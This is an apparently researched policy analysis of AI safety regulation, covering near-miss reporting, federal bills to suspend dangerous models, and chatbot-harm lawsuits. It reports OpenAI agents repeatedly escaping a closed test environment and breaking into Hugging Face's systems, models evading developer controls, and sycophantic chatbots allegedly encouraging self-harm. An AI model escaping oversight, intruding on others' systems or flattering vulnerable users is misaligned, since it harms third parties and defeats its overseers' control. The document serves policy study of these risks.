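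Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He has a good case on reporting. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Such incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

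### Near misses in factories and mines

Older safety laws commonly require firms to report near misses. In Great Britain, the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 (RIDDOR) list "dangerous occurrences" that firms must report even if nobody is injured. These include the collapse of a crane and the sudden release of 500 kilograms of flammable gas in the open air. The firm must notify the regulator without delay and send a report within ten days, but it does not have to estimate how many people the occurrence could have killed.

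Australian mining law uses the term "high potential incident". Queensland's coal mining Act defines one as an event that causes, or has the potential to cause, a significant adverse effect on someone's safety or health. In New South Wales, the term includes some events that would have endangered people if anyone had been nearby, so a roof fall in an empty roadway can count.

A similar rule for AI would take into account what the same behaviour could have done elsewhere. Hugging Face stores models and data, but hospitals and water companies also depend on computers that a skilled attacker can break into. Breaking into a hospital's network does not necessarily harm its patients, and nobody has a sound estimate of how often an escaped agent would kill someone. A list like RIDDOR's makes such an estimate unnecessary. It could require a report whenever a model reaches the internet from a closed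 test, alters its own logs or enters another organisation's system without permission. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had a reportable incident in May, more than six weeks before the intrusion.

The EU's Code of Practice partly takes this approach, since it requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches even if they injure nobody. But lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model still in development, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model.

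### Learning from events that kill nobody

Near misses are most useful when disasters are too rare to learn from. Suppose an industry averages two dangerous events a year and one in 100 turns into a disaster, so it has a disaster about once in 50 years. If dangerous events double to four a year, the chance of getting through the next five years without a disaster falls only from 90% to 82%, so people who counted only disasters could easily miss the change. But the expected number of dangerous events over those five years rises from 10 to 20, and the chance of seeing 15 or more rises from about 8% to about 90%.

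Studying smaller events helps prevent disasters only if both have the same causes. The minor injuries at Texas City did not have the same causes as the disaster there. An agent that escapes from a test and attacks a company is much closer to the disaster SB 53 is meant to prevent, because a deadlier attack could begin in the same way.

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without the number of tests, or comparable figures from other developers, nobody can tell whether the total is high because OpenAI's agents escape unusually often or because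 its staff are unusually good at finding escapes in the logs. A law that punished companies for high counts would encourage them to stop searching.

The same concern explains why legislators would exempt some tests. Society benefits when developers try to make their models misbehave in a closed environment, and a duty to report every success might discourage these tests. The argument for an exemption is much weaker once the model has left that environment and entered someone else's computers.

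Reports are of little use unless someone investigates them. According to The Decoder, METR has urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and study the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Independent researchers investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's management from the inquiry. At Toddbrook, the government chose the reviewer, and he examined the whole safety regime.

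### Investigations and a lawsuit

US officials relied mainly on general consumer and nuisance law in their response. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve its records and said it might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and had subpoenaed the company by 1 October. Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports.

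The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing material. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success, and some proposed new laws such as the AI Kill Switch Act.

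On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, claiming that the company misled the public about its safeguards, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Four advocacy groups made similar claims against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in a separate complaint that month, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

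Neither of the state's claims depends on a death toll or a single incident, so Bonta can present more than 80 losses of control as one continuing danger. The fines he seeks are small, at $2,500 per violation per defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of OpenAI's two legal entities, the fines would total $400,000. The request for an injunction matters more because, if the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, a power that SB 53 does not give to any safety official.

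## US federal proposals for stopping a dangerous model

Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government stop a dangerous AI model. Two of them, a draft by Anthropic and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adopt California's fifty-person test with small changes. California uses the test to define which risks developers must assess and plan for. Both federal proposals also use it to limit when the government may suspend a model.

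The difference between a duty to plan and a limited power to stop models matters most when nobody knows how bad an attack would be. Suppose a developer thinks its model could help someone release a germ that would kill between 5 and 500 people. A developer with a duty to plan can include that risk in its assessment and loses little if the true figure turns out to be low. But an official with the limited power cannot stop the model without showing a risk of more than 50 casualties.

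Older safety laws seldom require an official to estimate deaths before stopping a dangerous activity. The British chemical regulator, for example, must close a plant with "seriously deficient" safety measures whatever the likely death toll. American legislators have mostly relied on numerical thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that the current US bills all define catastrophic risk by a high number of casualties or a high dollar amount.

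### The suspension of June 2026

The US government has already stopped two frontier models without a casualty test. Anthropic halted access to them on 12 June 2026 because of export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

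One of the models was Fable. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, writes that the controls in practice required Anthropic to withdraw Fable from the public entirely, and calls the result a de facto licensing regime. The Commerce Department acted because of a vulnerability, and LawAI says that whether it was right to act depends on whose account of the vulnerability one believes.

The department could therefore act without estimating how many people the models might kill. But a company has little basis for contesting a power with no stated threshold, and Anthropic had reason to worry about how officials might use this one, since the same administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, called existing federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan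 makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft law, the AEGIS Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how it would work:

1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically examine a company and its frontier models. The company may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
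2. If they find an imminent risk of a listed kind, they tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department can then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to halt the model.
4. The judge decides whether to order the suspension.

The risk must be foreseeable and imminent. It must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's controls.

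The list, as reported, is shorter than California's, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A California developer has to assess whether its model could give expert help with a nerve agent, but a federal judge could not suspend the model for that reason. Anthropic says the draft represents proposals from a framework it published in June. According to Quartz (2026), that framework named a fourth danger, the use of AI to speed up AI development, which is missing from the reported list.

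The draft would also bar any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Commerce Department would need a judge to do what it did without one in June. The draft would give the government an explicit power to stop models but remove broader powers it already uses.

The News International reports criticism that the thresholds are high and that the proposal was written by a company it would regulate. Anthropic's spokesperson called the policies "sensible" and told Reuters that the government would gain the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI described the proposal as "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

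Anthropic wrote the draft, which is a good reason to read it closely but does not show that its thresholds are wrong. Requiring a judge's order would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. The reporting deadline looks weaker because the 72 hours start when the evaluators finish, so an evaluator who becomes alarmed in the first week of a three-month review could apparently wait until the end to report the concern.

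### Evidence of an imminent risk before release

The test is hardest to meet before a model goes on sale, because no customer can be about to attack anyone with a model they don't yet have. Evaluators can still measure what the model would make possible. They could compare how well two groups of biology students plan the steps of growing a dangerous virus, one with the model's help and the other with only a search engine. They could also measure how long skilled testers take to get around the model's refusals.

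An invented example shows how far such evidence would go. Suppose that three groups a year would try to use the model to make a biological weapon. Each would have a 2% chance of success with the model and a 0.5% chance without it, and half the successful attacks would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The number of such attacks that the model adds each year is

3 × (0.02 − 0.005) × 0.5 = 0.0225

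or about one every 44 years. That is more than a hundred times HSE's limit of once in 5,000 years, although HSE counts only deaths.

Yet the chance of such an attack in the first three months after release would be only about 1 in 180. A judge who took "imminent" to mean that an attack was about to happen would probably refuse to suspend the model. The developer's lawyers could also dispute every figure, since there is no record of similar attacks to base them on. In *MetLife*, regulators lost partly because they had not estimated the losses they feared.

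The casualty threshold is less of an obstacle here than the word "imminent". The proposals require a *risk* of more than 50 casualties, so a toll that high need not be the most likely outcome. A germ that spreads from person to person could easily reach it.

When a model might escape, the difficulty is instead showing how much harm would follow. An unreleased model can escape its developer's computers, as OpenAI's agents did more than once before they broke into Hugging Face. If a company restarted the same agents with the same faulty controls, evaluators would have strong evidence that another escape was imminent. But they would struggle to show that the escape could kill or injure more than 50 people, since the first attack hurt nobody. The $1 billion alternative might be easier to prove, but evaluators would still have to predict which systems the agents would enter and what they would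 do there.

A law could avoid both problems by allowing a suspension when a powerful model's safeguards are seriously deficient. Evaluators can show such a deficiency before release, for example if testers defeat the safeguards in an afternoon. Someone would have to define adequate safeguards, and a hostile administration could abuse a vague definition. But the dispute would be about the model and its safeguards, which evaluators can examine, rather than about how many people a future attack might kill.

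### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan in July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would not need a judge's permission, and an order could cover development and use inside the company as well as release.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now, even if the deaths it could cause are not near. The model in the example would qualify as soon as it was on sale, because it would already have raised the chance of an attack. A developer could object that every existing risk is "present", so this reading makes "imminent" pointless. The objection is reasonable, and a court would have to settle it unless Congress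 said how soon or how likely the harm must be.

The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer must normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close. If the developer uses all the time allowed to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary uses all the time allowed to decide, the order runs as follows:

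| Day | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides, after a hearing, whether adequate evidence supports the order |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |

A final order must have a written factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding on the facts at that time. The Secretary has the burden of proof at the hearing but also decides the result, and may appoint the hearing officer.

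Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary could therefore impose a suspension as long as the one in June, which lasted 18 days, without a judge ever considering the evidence. The developer can challenge a final order in the same Washington court that Anthropic's draft names. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but the model normally stays suspended during the case.

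A developer with a safe model may therefore lose several weeks of sales to delay under the FRONTIER Act, whereas delay under Anthropic's draft leaves the public exposed to a dangerous model while the department persuades a judge.

Unless an order provides otherwise, suspending a model also suspends modified versions of it and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could largely avoid the suspension by selling a slightly altered copy. Violations can cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

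The largest developers would also have to hire licensed evaluators to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. The rule in *Edwards* is stricter because it can require a cheap safety measure even when an activity already does more good than harm. If the evaluators find that a model fails the bill's test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

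The reporting rules cover many more situations than the power to stop a model. A developer must report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, says that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, but that the government could "still only act on large events". This is slightly unfair, because the Secretary could act on a risk before any event. But to act after a harmless escape, the Secretary would still have to connect the escape to a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

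The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the rule in similar terms. The limit applies only to restrictions imposed for that reason. Officials who feared espionage, for example, could argue that they could still use export controls, so the bill might not prevent another suspension like the one in June.

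On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. The revision would leave state laws in force where they give more protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

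### Kill switches and tests before release

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) relies on incidents that have already happened. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

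It is easier to prove that an incident happened than that one will happen, but the bill might not cover the intrusion that prompted it. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. The intrusion began in a test, and the model that did most of the damage was never for sale. The state's lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents entered another company's computers, and that one of the two models was already on the market in a safer version. Congress could remove the doubt about testing by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

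Another gap is that the revenue condition may exclude new models. The shutdown power applies to an operator that offers a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, the power would not cover a model's first months on sale, because the model would have no revenue from the year before. The 15-day reporting period is also long compared with the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

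A law that requires tests before a model's release doesn't depend on anyone predicting an imminent disaster. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such a law in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a mandatory programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model without complying. The department would estimate the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior".

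Under this arrangement, the developer must wait while officials look for evidence, as the owner of a new chemical plant must wait for the regulator's conclusions. Officials do not have to show that 50 people are in danger before they can ask to see the model. The main drawback is that safe models are delayed too, and the delay could be long if the department had too few people able to run the tests. Testing before release also does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, unless the law treats internal use as a release.

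### Prospects after the midterm elections

In November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Their majorities take office in January, and bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed by then expire, though members can introduce them again. The main proposals stood as follows at the start of December:

| Proposal | Ground for stopping a model | Who stops it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
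| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, of a listed kind | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | "Present or impending" risk of the same size, of a listed kind | The Secretary of Commerce | In committee, with a revision under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | The Department of Homeland Security | In committee |

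Lieu wanted the House to pass his bill before the old Congress ended. House Democrats have elected him their chair, so he will have more influence over the agenda in January. Other bills could overtake these. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a rival House plan on 19 November. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune have worked on a bill that Cruz said would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, according to Semafor.

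Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", could veto a bill. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them.

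## Deaths and harm spread over many separate events

California's SB 53 and the federal proposals to suspend models mostly concern single large disasters. They largely leave out diffuse harm, which is spread over many people, places or years with no single event behind it. The main AI example so far is a series of deaths that families blame on conversations with chatbots. By 1 December 2026, a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). The best-known cases each concern a single user.

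### What the families allege

In October 2024 a mother sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, and Google in a Florida federal court over her son's suicide (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, an analysis for insurers, describes the case as the first to allege bodily injury from interaction with an AI chatbot.

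The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed that November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and "sycophantic", meaning too ready to agree with users.

Other suits involve different harms. The heirs of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut say that ChatGPT fed her son's delusions about her before he killed her and then himself. A woman with epilepsy died after she stopped taking her medication, allegedly on ChatGPT's advice, and her parents sued in October 2026. OpenAI responded that the model involved was an older one it had since withdrawn, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

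OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It says ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged him to seek help, he got around its safeguards, and he had a history of depression. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using the system "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Shafaq News' *Chatbot suicide suit*.

These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths that chatbots have caused. A family sues only if it finds the conversations and a lawyer willing to take the case, so some deaths linked to a chatbot will never reach a court. In some of the cases that do, the person might have died even without using the chatbot.

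Another 37 suits concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Authorities say an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school, and about two dozen others were injured. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's account for gun violence eight months earlier. OpenAI closed the account and says it did not know the user had opened another. The plaintiffs allege that safety staff wanted to alert the police but the company's public relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Even this attack, which left about 32 people dead or injured, would not meet California's fifty-person test.

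### What the courts have decided

By December 2026 the courts had ruled mainly on whether and where these cases could go ahead. The main unsettled question is whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI says that strict product liability should not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service.

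The companies made the same argument in *Garcia*. In May 2025 the judge let the claims about defective design and failure to warn proceed. She distinguished alleged flaws, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, from the ideas in the chatbot's output. Moody's reads this as a rejection of the service argument. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question remained open. The parties settled before the court decided whether the design had caused the death.

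A judge in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in early 2026 so that one court could handle their shared questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims, over people aged 16 to 48, among the eight cases in the original motion. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

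A federal ruling in April 2026 shows why a court cannot simply add these cases together. The estates of the Connecticut woman and her son had sued separately, and OpenAI wanted the federal court to dismiss the son's case or wait for the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, reasoning that a model might encourage self-harm without encouraging harm to others, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. A failure-to-warn claim also depends on which of those risks the company knew about.

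OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when criminals use factual information. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them.

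People who suffer psychological harm without a physical injury may have a weaker claim. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, an online gambling case, a federal court in New York dismissed claims based on addiction because the state's product liability law requires physical injury. Courts in other states may rule differently, but the case suggests that much of the diffuse harm from chatbots could go uncompensated.

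### California's separate law on companion chatbots

California did not leave these deaths entirely to the courts. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which also took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Customer service bots and some video game characters are exempt. The operator of a companion chatbot must:

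- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise
- maintain and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users at risk to a crisis service
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- report each year, from July 2027, how many times it referred users to crisis services.

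SB 243 has no severity threshold and applies regardless of how much computing power the developer used. An operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without the protocol, much as a mine operator in New South Wales may not start dangerous work without a management plan. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation and ask a judge to order changes.

The duties are fairly modest. No official has to approve the protocol or test whether it works. The annual count of referrals could rise simply because the company gets better at noticing problems, as could OpenAI's count of losses of control. Although ChatGPT can hold long personal conversations, OpenAI could argue that it is a general assistant, not a companion chatbot.

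### How the wording can exclude 120 deaths

An invented figure shows how much depends on the single-incident requirement. Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and leads to one added death a year for every 10 million of them:

1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 120

The 120 people die in different places and on different days. The total is more than twice California's threshold, but each incident kills one person. The table applies the wording of several laws to these deaths. (The mining rules do not cover chatbots, so the question is what the same words would do in a law on AI.)

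| Wording | Would the 120 deaths count? |
| --- | --- |
| SB 53: "a single incident" of a listed kind | No |
| SB 53 as drafted in July 2025: also a "scheme, or course of conduct" | Probably not, because the harm still had to be of a listed kind |
| Victoria's mining regulations: one incident | No |
| The model mining regulation: also "a series of recurring incidents" | Perhaps |
| EU AI Act: "significant" effects, with no need for a single incident | Perhaps, but a less advanced chatbot might do the same harm |

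Removing the words "single incident" would not be enough to make SB 53 cover the deaths. Plaintiffs in four of the early San Francisco suits accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against aiding suicide. SB 53 lists murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model, but not aiding suicide. The EU's voluntary Code comes closer to covering the deaths because it requires companies to assess harmful manipulation.

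SB 53 requires the deaths to arise from a single incident in which the model does something on the list, and here the model talks to 120 people separately. A lawyer could argue that the decision to release a faulty model is the single event behind the deaths, but that decision is not something the model does. The mining phrase fits better, because conversations with the same faulty model have at least as much in common as repeated collisions on a shared mine road.

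A rule could also limit the rate of harm, as aviation rules do, but a low rate can still add up to a large total. If each user talks to the chatbot for 50 hours a year, there is one death for every 500 million hours of use. The FAA allows a failure that could kill a few people to happen about once in 10 million flight hours. The chatbot would easily meet that standard, and would still meet it if it killed several thousand people a year. A rule for products with a billion users would therefore need to consider the total as well as the rate.

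### Dust as a precedent

Mining law already treats one kind of slow harm as a possible principal hazard. The New South Wales list includes air quality and dust alongside fires and floods. Bad air can quickly suffocate a whole crew, but fine coal dust usually harms miners over years by scarring their lungs. Each miner becomes ill at a different time, often long after breathing the dust that did the damage.

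Queensland's experience shows how such a disease can go unnoticed. Queensland officials believed they had eliminated coal workers' pneumoconiosis, or black lung. In 2015 doctors confirmed the first case in about thirty years, and more followed. Reviews found that miners had continued to have chest X-rays throughout, but doctors had often failed to recognise the disease on them. A parliamentary committee reported in 2017 that the systems for controlling dust and protecting miners' health had failed.

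The state has since cut the legal limit for fine coal dust from 3 to 1.5 milligrams per cubic metre of air. An inspector can enforce a limit like this during a single shift, without waiting decades to see who becomes ill. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot might be the share of test conversations in which it responds badly to someone in distress. Researchers would still have to show that the test predicts real harm, as they have for dust levels.

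The precedent is encouraging because it shows that legislators can put slow and sudden harm in the same category. But it also shows that slow harm can go unnoticed for decades when the people responsible for finding it think the problem is over.

### Why proof and timing are harder

Black lung is a distinctive disease with one known cause, but suicide has many causes, so a small increase is almost impossible to find in national statistics. If the chatbot's users had a yearly suicide rate of nine per 100,000 without the chatbot, which is close to the world average, 108,000 of them would be expected to die by suicide each year. Chance alone would typically change that number by about 330 from year to year, so nobody would notice an extra 120 deaths.

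An experiment would not settle the question either. If the company gave half its users a perfectly safe version, that half would have 60 fewer deaths, far too few to distinguish from chance. Researchers could learn more by studying groups at higher risk or less severe signs of harm, which are more common. Chat records also help in individual cases, but they show only what the chatbot and the user wrote, not what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently.

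Responsibility is also harder to assign when several things contributed to the harm. A retired miner may have worked at five mines, and each mine's owner could blame the others. Similarly, when a chatbot user dies, the company can point to the user's illness, family troubles or use of a rival's chatbot. The company may still have contributed to the death, but these other factors can make a court case long and uncertain.

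In some individual cases, the company had time to act. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes the family's claim that their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody warned them. In Tumbler Ridge, eight months passed between the alert and the attack. A company that reports every worrying conversation would expose many people who pose no danger, but these cases suggest that it can at least look for warning signs.

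A mine can be evacuated when methane levels rise, before an explosion. A regulator trying to prevent all 120 deaths gets no such warning, because they occur steadily, about one every three days, and the last is no easier to predict than the first. The regulator's best chance to act is probably before release or when the company changes the model, because a change can affect every user at once.

### New Zealand's focus on critical risks

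Covering every kind of harm also has a drawback, because a small firm has limited time for safety. New Zealand passed a law in July 2026 that prioritizes severe harm. It defines critical risks as those that could cause death, serious injury, serious illness or occupational disease, according to Creagh (2026), in *New Zealand enacts significant health and safety reforms*. From 1 April 2027, firms with fewer than 20 workers will have to manage only these risks and provide basic welfare facilities. Larger firms must still manage all risks but prioritize critical ones.

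This category is much wider than hazards that could kill many people at once. It includes hazards that could kill only one person, and a slow disease can qualify. The law mainly excludes harm that is common but seldom fatal. The Employers and Manufacturers Association (EMA, 2026) says that strains, sprains and back injuries are the most common workplace injuries and would not meet the test, and neither would stress, fatigue or workplace violence.

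Suppose 100,000 people work for small firms. Each year 4,000 of them hurt their backs and miss two weeks of work each, and two others die in accidents. The back injuries lead to 8,000 lost weeks of work. If each of the dead would have worked for another thirty years, at 48 weeks a year, the deaths lead to 2,880. The example shows how much harm a firm may ignore if it looks only for risks that could kill or maim, even though most people would rightly say that a death is far worse than lost working time.

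Unions, business leaders and safety professionals made a similar objection in a joint letter. The New Zealand Institute of Safety Management's *Workforce Safety* (2026) says the exemption would remove protections at more than 90% of businesses, which employ a quarter of the workforce. The groups supported the aim of reducing paperwork but wanted the government to help small firms instead of exempting them.

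Brooke van Velden, the minister responsible, replied that the old system was confusing and had "distracted from the risks that really matter". New Zealand Government's *Major overhaul to health and safety laws passes final reading* (2026) sets out her case that clearer priorities will prevent more deaths and serious injuries while freeing firms to spend money elsewhere. The Texas City disaster gives this argument some support, because BP's managers were watching minor injuries while the risk of an explosion grew, though they could have watched both. For small firms, the reform drops the less severe risks altogether, which is harder to defend than putting severe risks first.

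It is also unclear how firms will apply the test. *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Act 2026*, a legal commentary, says it is not always easy to decide what is "likely" to cause a serious event. The reform might not last, because the Labour Party promised before the November 2026 election to repeal it if elected.

### A duty without a death threshold

New South Wales took almost the opposite approach to AI at work. In February 2026 its parliament passed the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026*, which defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that these systems do not put its workers' health and safety at risk.

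A delivery company, for example, might use software that gives its drivers more stops than they can safely make. The risk might be exhaustion, a crash or constant anxiety about targets, and the duty would apply without an estimate of how many drivers might die. The company would have to consider reducing the number of stops or letting drivers refuse some. It could not escape the duty by blaming the firm that sold it the software. In *NSW WHS Laws*, the lawyer True (2026) says that even the smallest businesses have the duty and should look for excessive workloads, intrusive monitoring and biased decisions.

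Existing powers may also cover this kind of harm. *NSW WHS Laws* cites an Employment Hero report that the state's safety regulator halted a restructuring at the University of Technology Sydney because of a "serious and imminent risk of psychological harm". The case was not about an AI system, but it shows that an inspector can treat psychological harm as imminent and stop its cause before anyone is injured.

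The new duty would not help most of the people in the chatbot suits, because it protects workers and falls on the business that uses a system. It does not cover a teenager talking to a chatbot at home. It also requires no special plan or safety case for an AI system that could cause a disaster. Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty* noted that when parliament passed the law, the government had not announced when most of it would begin. The law is useful mainly as a model for a general duty, to which a special category for disasters could be added.

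### Catastrophe by accumulation

Some researchers think that a series of smaller harms could end in catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its long-term potential, as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls this the decisive view and sets out an alternative, the accumulative view. On this view, AI causes many harms that each seem bearable, such as manipulation, lost trust and economic disruption. Together they weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

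If that is right, diffuse harm and catastrophe are not entirely separate. An investigator who looked only at the final shock, perhaps a cyberattack or a financial panic, would miss most of the cause. A law with a single-incident requirement would also leave out the earlier harms, because none would have been large enough to count.

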